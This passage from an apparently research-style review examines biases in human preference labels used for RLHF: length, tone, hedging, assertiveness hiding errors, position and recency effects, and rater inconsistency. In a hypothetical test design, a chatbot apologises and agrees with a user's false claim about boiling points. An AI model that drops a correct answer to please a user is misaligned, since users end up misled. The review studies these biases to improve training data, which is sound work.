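| Positive tone | Not included | 0.015 | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | Not included | −0.026 | 49.4% |
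| Negative tone | Not included | −0.043 | 48.9% |
| Very negative tone | Not included | −0.003 | 49.9% |

Length has by far the largest effect in both years. Formatting has little effect once length is controlled for, partly because formatted answers tend to be long. When LMSYS left length out of the 2024 regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

These formatting effects are much smaller than the one Movva and colleagues found in Arena votes, where responses with more headings, lists and bold text won about 59.5% of the time. Movva and colleagues controlled for length but not for which model wrote the response. Style control accounts for the model, so if a strong model formats nearly all of its answers heavily, the regression may attribute some of the benefit of formatting to the model's strength. The two studies also use different units, since Movva and colleagues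 compared only pairs with a noticeable difference in formatting.

Even so, controlling for style changed the ranking considerably. In 2024, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Whether the adjusted ranking is fairer depends on why voters like long answers. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may be better, for example when an answer to a reasoning question explains each step. Accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain the preference, because Fradkin and colleagues found that longer responses won more often even with accuracy held constant. The extra text may have made those responses more complete or only made them look thorough.

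*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared voters with AI judges on 5,000 Arena questions. Given the same responses, voters cared more about length than any of the six AI judges did. They also cared more about creative, engaging writing and less about bold text. On technical questions alone, the researchers found no significant differences between people and AI judges, though they had fewer votes. These results only compare the two groups, so they don't show how much length matters to either.

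Other rankings have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that adjusts for length, formatting and even loading time. Arena still maintains a style-controlled ranking for text. When andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent model, Gemini Flash 3.5, was missing from the published data, someone at Arena added it. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site also began ranking models using reward models based on millions of its users' votes. Unless Arena corrects these reward models for style, they will probably rate longer answers higher, as the voters do.

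### Cheerfulness and rudeness

The effects of tone look much larger before adjusting for other differences between the responses. Chen and colleagues report that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive ones did so 59% of the time. But positive responses were often longer, and some came from stronger models, so these win rates don't measure the effect of tone alone. The adjusted coefficients aren't in the same units as the win rates, but they suggest that tone accounts for only a small part of the advantage.

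Their categories also combine several of the qualities in the table about eggs. "Positive" covers friendly, supportive and slightly cheerful answers, so it doesn't separate warmth from cheerfulness. "Neutral" means calm, factual and straightforward, as many polite answers are. A preference for positive over neutral responses is therefore a preference for liveliness or friendliness more than for politeness.

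Evidence on cheerfulness outside Arena is mixed. Maia Polo and colleagues also studied BigGen Bench, where people had scored responses against detailed criteria. On one group of sentiment measures, people rewarded positive language more than the AI judges did, but two other measures leaned the other way.

Raters object to rudeness more clearly than they reward extra politeness. In the Arena votes, neutral responses beat negative ones 64% of the time, and negative tone has the largest adjusted coefficient of the five. In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found that rejected responses had very high toxicity scores more often than chosen ones. Movva and colleagues found that a neutral tone without profanity was among the most successful features in that dataset.

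Some of the penalty for a negative tone may be a penalty for disagreement. The category includes responses that sound "mildly critical", and a response that corrects a user can easily sound that way. Chen and colleagues told Gemini to judge only each response's style and to ignore whether the subject was positive or negative, but completely separating the two would be hard.

Users occasionally want rudeness. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that many of these users had jokingly asked the chatbot to insult them and were rewarding it for complying. Counting polite words would make these votes look like evidence against politeness.

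### A penalty for hedging

If raters like confident answers, they might reward phrases such as "I'm certain", punish phrases such as "I'm not sure", or both. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for both kinds of phrase in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF.

| Phrases in the response | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
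| Express uncertainty ("I think", "perhaps") | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Express certainty ("I'm sure") | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Raters chose about 47% of the responses that expressed uncertainty and 48% of those that expressed certainty. In direct comparisons, they preferred hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those that expressed certainty. They also preferred plain responses to those that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

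The bias is modest, and its cause is unclear from phrases alone. A model may hedge when it has little to say, so raters could be rejecting a vague answer rather than the hedging itself. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its labels may not reflect human choices. But other studies had similar results. Movva and colleagues found that uncertain or evasive responses did 14 points worse in HH-RLHF, and Li and colleagues found that Arena voters gave little credit for admitting limits.

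An experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps explain why "I'm certain" adds nothing. They asked 25 people 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. When the chatbot hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it used a plain opening such as "The answer is…", so people evidently already hear a plain statement as confident.

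Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on the four datasets, and it penalized hedging far more than the raters did. On questions about capitals, it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that raters would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time, but they actually preferred it only slightly more than 50% of the time. The test may exaggerate the difference because the reward model scored the openings alone, whereas it was trained on complete responses.

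### Errors behind an assertive tone

The datasets can show that confident wording correlates with winning, but not that it affects raters' judgement. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving models hidden instructions before each request to change their tone. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. Two more asked for complex or simple language. For comparison, the models also wrote responses without these instructions.

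Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the resulting 1,500 texts. One scored overall quality, another marked errors, and the third rated how assertive and complex each text was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended, although these raters also tended to see simpler texts as less assertive.

The hidden instructions might have changed the number of errors in the texts as well as their tone, so Hosking and colleagues also marked the errors in a sample themselves. Measured against those marks, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts and fewer in the cautious ones.

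Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in the texts written without a tone instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts were usually shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Their tone apparently made the crowdworkers suspicious when they had less reason to be. By contrast, the crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, even though the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

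This part of the study supports a causal conclusion because the researchers used hidden instructions to set how assertive each text was. In ordinary data, a model might sound assertive mainly when its answers are correct, and raters would then be right to find fewer errors in assertive responses. The researchers also marked errors themselves to estimate how many each text really had. The tone could have affected their marks too, but this would probably make the measured difference between them and the crowdworkers smaller.

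The study's best-known result, a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, does not support the same conclusion. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertive responses are better or whether people perceive good responses as more assertive. The correlation for complexity, 0.53, is similarly ambiguous. Ordinary responses would probably also show a lower correlation, because the researchers deliberately widened the range of tone in their experiment.

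The scores for each instruction are somewhat more informative. Texts written under the assertive instruction received slightly higher quality scores than those written without it, and the cautious texts received the lowest scores. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues removed refusals when they compared error rates, but the remaining cautious texts were shorter and may have been less useful. The cautious instruction therefore lowered the scores, but the change in tone may not be the only reason.

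An assertive tone can lead raters to choose a false answer more often even if they care about accuracy. Suppose raters always reject an error they notice and otherwise choose at random. If they notice 40% of errors in plain responses, they choose the accurate response 40% + (60% × 50%) = 70% of the time. If an assertive tone cuts that share to 20%, they choose the accurate response only 60% of the time, even though they value accuracy just as much.

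### When length and confidence are good signs

Length and confidence have better support than politeness, although the claim mentions neither. The evidence for length is strongest on Arena, where its effect was almost the same in 2024 and 2025. It is much weaker in HH-RLHF, where chosen texts were only about 16 characters longer than rejected ones on average, and in HelpSteer2, where helpfulness scores were almost unrelated to verbosity. The penalty for hedging in preference labels is smaller than the effect of length on Arena, but confidence is the only one of these qualities that a controlled experiment has shown to hide errors.

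Rewarding length is reasonable when the extra words inform the user. Explaining why a belief is mistaken makes a correction longer, for example, but gives the user reasons to accept it. The polite answer about eggs is also longer, but the extra words add no information about eggs.

Tone and formatting can also have value of their own. In the Manning edition of his book on RLHF, Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information it presents, and that users would still benefit if training only made models more fun. Someone assembling a shelf, for instance, can follow a numbered list more easily than a paragraph. This is a good reason to want some style effects in preference labels, but not those that make a wrong answer seem right.

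Confidence is a good sign of quality when a model is more confident about its correct answers. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, and nearly all of their prompts told the model to say how certain it was, to explain its reasoning, or both. Answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. A rater who couldn't check the facts could therefore sensibly have chosen the confident answer, although it would have been wrong almost half the time. Current models know much more, so these percentages are out of date.

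Confidence can also be very useful when it is reliable. In a version of the capitals game where the chatbot sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, participants made the correct decision in 97% of rounds. In another version, the chatbot stated some wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds, and participants relied on those answers 73% of the time. Even after the chatbot became reliable in the later rounds, these participants made more mistakes than the first group.

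The participants in these games found out after every round whether the chatbot had been right. Even with a reliable chatbot, they needed about 20 rounds to learn how much to trust its wording. Raters rarely get such feedback. An Arena voter, for example, finds out which models wrote the answers but not which answer was correct.

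## Recency: four different things the word can mean

Recency can refer to when something was said in a conversation, where it appears on the rater's screen, or how old a fact is. A rater may care about one of these without caring about the others. Suppose someone plans a trip to Lisbon with a chatbot over six messages. People could call any of the following four effects a preference for recency.

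| Sense | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The last turns dominate the rating | The chatbot gets the flight times wrong early on but ends with a good restaurant tip, and the user gives the whole conversation five stars. | Have people rate each response as well as the conversation, and see which responses best predict the overall rating. |
| The response read last wins | A rater compares two equally good hotel suggestions and picks the one shown second. | Show the same pair in both orders. |
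| The latest message wins | The user set a limit of €80 a night at the start and now asks for a sea view. The rater prefers a €200 room with a view to an €80 room without one. | Put the same statement early in some conversations and late in others. |
| Newer information wins | Two responses give the same museum opening hours, and the rater prefers the one that cites a page from this month. | Change only the date. |

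Some of these choices may be sensible. The user might have decided to spend more, and the museum might have changed its hours.

No study found so far directly tests whether recency, in any of its four senses, outweighs factual accuracy in the kind of labels used for RLHF. There is, however, some evidence about whether three of the four effects exist.

### The last turns of a conversation

Psychologists have found that people sometimes give extra weight to what they learn first (the primacy effect) and sometimes to what they learn last (the recency effect). *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) summarises this research. In a list, the items at both ends tend to count more than those in the middle. The recency effect is stronger when people judge immediately, as raters do when they score a chat as soon as it ends.

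Smith and colleagues looked for the effect in their own data. Each crowdworker chatted with one of four chatbots, all now outdated, and marked whether each of its six responses was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, they scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 on the same qualities. In a regression on roughly 270 conversations, marks for later responses generally predicted the final score better than marks for earlier ones. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers may remember the latest turns more strongly.

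There are at least two other explanations. First, every conversation opened with "Hi!", so the first replies were often greetings that gave crowdworkers little to judge. In another part of the study, crowdworkers chose between two models' replies at every turn. In one comparison, the model that the researchers expected to do better won 63% of all choices, and 67% with the first turn excluded. Second, by the sixth reply a crowdworker has an opinion of the whole conversation, which could influence both the sixth mark and the final score.

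Success at the end also mattered in conversations with a goal. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers judge 40 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A suggestion that the film seeker accepted in the final turn affected the overall rating more than success in earlier turns did. This may not reflect a bias in memory, because the goal was to find a film. Some crowdworkers said they were satisfied with a slow recommender as long as it found something in the end.

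Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, report that later turns have more effect on conversation ratings, though they give no figures for this. Another of their findings supports forgetting as the explanation. The average of annotators' marks for single responses matched annotators' ratings of whole conversations reasonably well, but it didn't match the ratings from the people who had held the conversations. The conversations were spoken, and Ghazarian and colleagues point out that a speaker can forget what happened, while an annotator can reread the transcript. If forgetting causes the effect, it should be weaker in text chats, where raters can scroll up.

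Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Enjoy Your Talk*, writing that early turns have a disproportionate effect on how good an interaction seems. They cite *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025), but that study didn't estimate how much each turn counts. Its researchers took about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated for satisfaction, turned each message into an embedding, and measured distances such as that between the first prompt and the first response, and the average distance from one turn to the next.

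Satisfaction was highest when the first response was far from the prompt and the rest of the conversation was stable. It was lowest when the first response was close to the prompt and the conversation then jumped around. These distances don't measure the quality of a turn, but Gooding and Grefenstette interpret the first pattern as users rewarding a recovery from an early error. That suggests users can forgive a bad start, so the results don't favour early turns. They also don't show that the last turns matter most, because the measure of stability covers the whole conversation.

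The weights that Gong and colleagues use in their main results don't give early turns extra influence. The first two turns get 10% each, and the others share the remaining 80% equally. In a ten-turn conversation, every turn therefore gets 10%. In a five-turn conversation, the last three turns get about 27% each, so the early turns count less. The scores also come from an AI judge, so they provide no evidence about people.

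### Why a shared history cancels out

Even if raters do give the last turns extra weight, this would hardly affect most preference labels. Suppose a rater's impression of a six-turn conversation is a weighted sum of the quality of each response:

impression = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₆q₆

Extra weight on the last turn can reverse a comparison between two whole conversations. For example, one chatbot might give five responses worth 5 points each and a last one worth 2, while another gives five worth 3 each and a last one worth 5. If all six responses count equally, the first chatbot has the higher average, 4.5 to 3.3. If the last response counts as much as the other five together, the second chatbot wins, 4.0 to 3.5.

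In HH-RLHF and the HelpSteer preference datasets, though, the two responses continue the same conversation. The first five terms are identical and disappear from the comparison, leaving

difference in impression = w₆ × (quality of A − quality of B)

The better final response wins for any positive w₆. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, Wang and colleagues gave annotators an average of 3.5 turns of earlier conversation and asked them to compare only the final responses. The earlier turns can still affect what makes a final response good, but they do so as context, not through the weight each turn gets.

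The effect could matter more on Chatbot Arena, where voters can ask both models follow-up questions before voting and each model continues from its own earlier answers. It could also matter when a company asks users to rate a finished conversation. Testing it against correctness would require pairs of conversations with the same number of factual errors, with the errors early in one and late in the other.

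### The response shown second

Several datasets record whether raters chose the first or the second response. Wang and colleagues found that raters slightly preferred the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference. *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark in which people compare role-played replies, reports a preference of about the same size.

| Judgement | Second response better | First response better | Second response's share, excluding ties |
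|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, direct choice | 41.6% | 36.5% | 53% |
| HelpSteer2, separate helpfulness scores | 39.3% | 33.9% | 54% |
| *SocialArena*, votes | 43.6% | 39.2% | 53% |

The HelpSteer2-Preference figures cover more than 7,000 pairs with a winner, so chance is very unlikely to explain the lean toward the second response. Wang and colleagues offer two possible causes. The response that annotators saw later may have made a stronger impression (a recency bias), or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The helpfulness scores, which annotators gave before choosing between the responses, show the same lean and are consistent with both causes. The second responses may have been better, or annotators may have read both responses before scoring and scored the later one more generously.

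In HelpSteer3-Preference, the direction of the lean depends on the category. The scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Average scores lean slightly towards the second response for general questions (0.030), science and mathematics (0.023) and languages other than English (0.042), but more clearly towards the first for code (−0.128). These opposite leans largely cancel out, so the overall average is −0.003. The code lean is about twice as large as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference (0.065), and in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues again say that it could come from the annotators or from an uneven distribution of models.

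Programmers might stop at the first piece of code that looks workable, which would be the opposite of a recency bias. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) guards against this in data from Copilot Arena, an editor extension that offers programmers two ways to complete their code. The researchers kept only the cases in which the programmer accepted the second suggestion, because someone who accepts the first may never have looked at the other. They didn't measure how often this happens.

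### The same pair in both orders

Showing people the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, avoids the problem of uneven models. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model answers in several languages, did this for a random 10% of its comparisons. The human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, so position could have decided fewer than 10% of verdicts.

Even some of those changes probably had nothing to do with order, because people also change their minds when they judge the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The tasks differ too much from those in *PARIKSHA* to compare the results directly, but a reversal on its own is weak evidence of position bias.

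Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, counted how often people chose the same position when they saw the same two responses in both orders. Someone picking at random would choose the first response both times in about 25% of pairs, and the second both times in another 25%. The researchers report only the higher of these two rates, which was 20%. This is less than random picking would produce, so the raters were responding to the text at least some of the time. But without the other rate, we can't tell whether they favored one position. If it was also 20%, they had no position bias.

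These studies test the effect of the order on the screen, which may differ from the order of reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed raters' reading with a mouse-tracking interface. Raters often didn't finish the response they rejected, and they were more likely to reread the one they chose, perhaps to confirm their decision. The response a rater reads last may therefore be the one they have already decided to pick, so a link between reading a response last and choosing it wouldn't by itself show that reading order affected the choice.

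The evidence suggests that order has a small effect on human labels, and that the direction of the effect varies. A 53% win rate is lower than the 58% win rate of the response with the higher accuracy score in the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed. But the two figures come from different raters and tasks, and none of the order studies above reports whether the favoured position more often held an incorrect response.

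### How random order turns a bias into noise

Developers can prevent most of the harm from a position bias by randomising which response comes first. Suppose raters automatically pick the second response in 6% of pairs, which would produce a 53% win rate between equally good responses. In the other 94%, they choose the more accurate response 75% of the time. The overall win rate of the more accurate response depends on where the developers put it:

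- always second: (94% × 75%) + 6% = 76.5%
- always first: 94% × 75% = 70.5%
- in random order: (94% × 75%) + (6% × 50%) = 73.5%

When the order is random, the automatic choices help the accurate response as often as they hurt it. They still pull its win rate towards 50%, so developers need more labels to measure the same preference.

A standard reward model also scores each response separately, without information about which one the rater saw first. It can pick up a position bias only if position correlates with something in the text. For example, if raters favoured the second response and a developer always put a new model's responses second, the reward model might learn to prefer that model's style. Randomising the order removes this correlation, and Smith and colleagues did so when they asked crowdworkers to choose between two replies.

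Randomising the order within each pair doesn't remove every order effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how raters may tire, become more skilled or judge new examples against earlier ones. If these changes affect both responses in a pair equally, they too mostly add noise. They could do more damage if a developer put all the difficult factual questions at the end of a long session, when raters were least willing to check anything.

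### What the rater did just before scoring

The task that comes before a judgement may also influence it. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment on ten kinds of error, one group of crowdworkers checked each text for errors and then gave it an overall score. A separate group gave overall scores without ever seeing the list of errors. For almost every kind of error, the first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with the error marks. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning that checking for particular errors changed what the crowdworkers valued.

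Part of the difference could arise without priming, because the same people provided the error marks and one set of scores. A crowdworker who missed a false date would neither mark it nor lower their score for it, while someone in the other group might notice the date and give a lower score. The error marks would then match the first group's scores better even if the checklist had no influence.

The average scores suggest that the checklist may have had some effect. Raters who hadn't seen it put the model Falcon 40B slightly ahead of MPT 30B, at 3.79 to 3.76. Those who had just checked for errors put MPT 30B ahead, at 3.77 to 3.66. MPT 30B had fewer errors of most kinds, although it had slightly more factual ones. The differences are small enough that chance might explain them. Even a real effect wouldn't show that raters reward recency over accuracy, because it could favour accuracy if developers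 asked raters to check the facts immediately before choosing.

### The latest message or an earlier one

A rater may prefer a response that follows the user's latest message over one that fits what the user or the chatbot established earlier. This is clearest when the user pushes back. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the user replies, "No, it's higher." One response explains the answer again, and the other apologises and agrees.

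A vote for the apology would count as framing alignment, because the response accepts a false belief. It would also favour the latest message over the earlier correct answer. To separate the two effects, a researcher could put the false claim in the user's first message in some conversations and in the last message in others. If the agreeing response won 58% of the time either way, agreement alone would explain the result. If it won 58% of the time when the claim came first and 66% when it came last, the later position would seem to increase the preference for agreement.

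When a user pushes back, though, they may sound annoyed, and a response that gives way contradicts what the chatbot just said. A rater might reward that response for calming the user down or penalize it for inconsistency. The hotel example avoids these problems because it involves no false belief and no argument, but the researcher would have to make clear that the €80 limit still applied. If the user had written "Actually, I can spend €200", following the latest message would be correct.

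None of the studies of agreement described earlier reports how its results depended on when the user made the claim, and no set of human preference labels found so far isolates pushback. The closest is probably *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose labels concern how a response uses what the chatbot remembers about the user. Its 87 participants gave 821 usable judgements on which of two responses they would rather receive, and the instructions didn't tell them to treat more personalisation as better. The labels can therefore help show when people want a chatbot to use earlier information, but they don't test whether people prefer a response that abandons a correct answer under pressure.

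Researchers could search existing datasets for users who dispute an answer, but the HelpSteer preference datasets would be a poor choice. Their longer conversations include real users' messages to ChatGPT. To avoid using ChatGPT's text, Wang and colleagues replaced its earlier replies with replies from other models, and showed annotators only the replacements. A message such as "No, that's wrong" might therefore follow an answer the user never saw. HH-RLHF doesn't have this problem, because its raters were replying to responses they had seen. Researchers would still need to check whether the user or the model was right in each dispute.

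### New facts and new dates

A preference for newer information can be a preference for accuracy. If a museum in Lisbon changed its opening hours last week, a response based on last year's page is wrong, and a rater who rejects it is rewarding accuracy. If the hours haven't changed for ten years, a response based on last year's page is as accurate as one based on today's.

A rater who can't check the hours might reasonably trust the newer page, because opening hours change. That preference would make less sense if the question were who designed the building. An experiment could separate these reasons for preferring the newer page by including both facts that have changed and facts that haven't, and by varying the source's date independently of the answer. In the conflict pair, the correct answer would have an old source and the wrong answer a new one. No study found so far has asked raters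 to choose between such answers.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on dates. It analysed human votes from SciArena, a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, to test whether voters favour newer citations, which may reflect more current science. Voters leaned slightly towards older citations, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. For comparison, a response with more content that its rival lacked was 4.2 percentage points more likely to win, a statistically significant effect.

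This is evidence against a strong general preference for new sources, at least in science. It may not apply to news or prices, where an old source is more likely to be wrong. Voters might also want recent papers on fast-moving subjects and classic papers on others, and these preferences could cancel out in the average. The analysis relates publication dates to votes, so it doesn't show whether the answers with older citations were also more accurate.

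Search Arena includes more questions where freshness matters. In one example from Miroyan and colleagues, the user preferred a response that cited a news outlet's sports section and contained more up-to-date information. The user may have been rewarding accuracy, but one example can't show how often this happens. Fresher facts and more precise details might also help explain why voters in the researchers' other experiment preferred the model with web search on factual questions.

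Changing facts also make old labels hard to check. Suppose a voter in 2024 chose a response that gave the correct price of a monthly bus pass, and the price has since gone up. A researcher who checks the answer against today's price would wrongly record a vote for a factual error. To measure whether raters reward accuracy, the researcher has to find out what the pass cost on the day of the vote.

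## How raters arrive at a label

We can say that raters prefer an agreeable answer to a true one only if they have a preference and would choose the same way tomorrow. Suppose a rater compares two answers about how often to descale a kettle, one recommending once a month and the other every three months. The rater has never thought about it and can't tell which is right, but has to pick one to reach the next pair. The resulting label looks the same as one from a professional kettle repairer.

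In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political question at different times, their answers correlated only weakly, as if many of them had no opinion to give. Later studies found that people often form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Position* and argue that it applies to RLHF.

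### Errors that cancel and errors that lean

Unstable choices do limited harm if they are random. Suppose 60% of attentive raters prefer the accurate response in a pair, and a fifth of the labels come from inattentive raters.

- If the inattentive raters choose at random, the accurate response wins (80% × 60%) + (20% × 50%) = 58% of the time.
- If they always choose the more confident response, which is the inaccurate one, the accurate response wins 80% × 60% = 48% of the time.

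Collecting more labels helps when raters' errors are random, but not when they lean one way. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 labels and about 1 point with 10,000. A large enough dataset would therefore show the accurate response ahead in the first case and, with equal confidence, behind in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random errors shrink the gap between the two scores from 0.41 to 0.32, while errors that lean one way turn it into −0.08. Even in the second case, most of the raters who read the answers properly prefer the accurate response.

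### Raters who defend the response they rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty paid participants recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. After each of ten choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the ten pages, it was the response they had rejected.

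Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person chose an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" through the planet Venus. The page then showed the rival answer in its place, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. Participants made their choices before the swap and may have had good reasons for them. They couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their explanations, and HH-RLHF responses are often hard to tell apart. Some participants also noticed more than they reported. In 34.5% of the explanations, they described the response they had actually chosen, and nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

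The experiment casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their choices. In 21% of the swaps, the participant's reason came from the response they had rejected. The written explanations in Community Alignment and the boxes users ticked in *DSArena* are therefore weak evidence of what led to raters' choices, even when the reasons are plausible.

Wu's participants also picked the same response as the existing HH-RLHF label only 56.1% of the time, less than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Wu asked only for the better response, and this difference in instructions may explain part of the low agreement. But if everyone leaned towards the same response in each pair and picked it two times out of three, two people would agree (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time. They would agree just as often if each had firm preferences that differed in 44% of pairs. Only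 asking the same person twice can separate these explanations, and Wu leaves that to future work.

### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs again. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". In the other comparisons, participants may sometimes have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice. Because strong preferences were more consistent, the researchers tested their own models only on those.

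Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers used embeddings to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

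The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because the researchers used a looser standard of similarity there. Four of the seven prompt pairs differed in meaning, so a gap between their scores could be reasonable. On the three pairs the researchers judged equivalent, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

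PRISM also contains exact repeats. One person rated the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot greets them back, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that the rater had no real opinion. The rater might also have been unsure what the numbers meant, which matters less when a rater only has to say which of two responses is better.

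In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. A rater who gives nearly everything a 95 will look consistent because the scores have little room to vary, so the measure may favour harsh raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

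These are also value judgments. Raters can't look up the correct harm score for a prompt, whereas the kettle's manual may well give the descaling interval. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's preferences to be more stable when one response is clearly better, so the 18.6% can't be used to estimate how many factual comparisons would change. But the preferences of a rater who doesn't know the facts could be just as unstable, because knowing that a correct answer exists doesn't help the rater tell which one it is.

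### A hypothesis about strain

Working conditions could push many raters' errors in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have not tested this on any preference labels.

In their simple model, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, so the overall chance rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises by 3 percentage points, however many labels the company collects.

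Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also shift together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

independent raters. This wouldn't change the size of the bias, but it would make it harder to measure. Checks that compare raters with their colleagues would also miss a shift that they all share. The numbers are illustrations, because nobody has measured f, δ or the correlation for preference raters.

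The evidence that such work is stressful comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validation should grow with exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records for each rater could check this. The hypothesis would be weakened if preferences stayed stable over time for the same topics, models and instructions.

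Even if this hypothesis is right, it would explain little about factual errors. The predicted effect is strongest in conversations about trauma or loneliness and weakest in neutral requests for information.

### Eight reward models check the labels

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes in HH-RLHF without going back to the original raters. They had eight leading reward models score both responses in each pair and counted how many scored the rater's choice higher.

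| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpful half | Harmless half | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the committee disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. None of the eight members agreed with the label for one pair, in which the user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater had chosen a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a dog bed and toys.

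The committee's reward models may share the raters' biases, since they also learn from preference data, some of it from people and some from other AI models. If the original raters and the committee both favor assertive answers, they will agree on an assertive falsehood, and the audit will count the label as reliable. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match people's true preferences, and used eight of them to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. However, using more models, like using more raters, doesn't cancel out biases they all share.

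To check the committee of reward models, three new annotators relabelled 160 of the pairs and explained their choices. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The more models had disagreed with a label, the more often the new annotators disagreed with it. When the whole committee and most of the new annotators rejected a label, Yeh and colleagues attributed it to a plain mistake in 64% of cases. This supports using the audit to find careless labels, but not to test factual accuracy, because the new annotators also followed their own idea of what was helpful and harmless.

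When the new annotators judged both responses bad, they cited misinformation or irrelevance 36% of the time. HH-RLHF raters couldn't reject both and had to pick one. When both responses are wrong, as two answers about the kettle could be, the label can't show whether the rater cares about accuracy.

### A different question about the same answers

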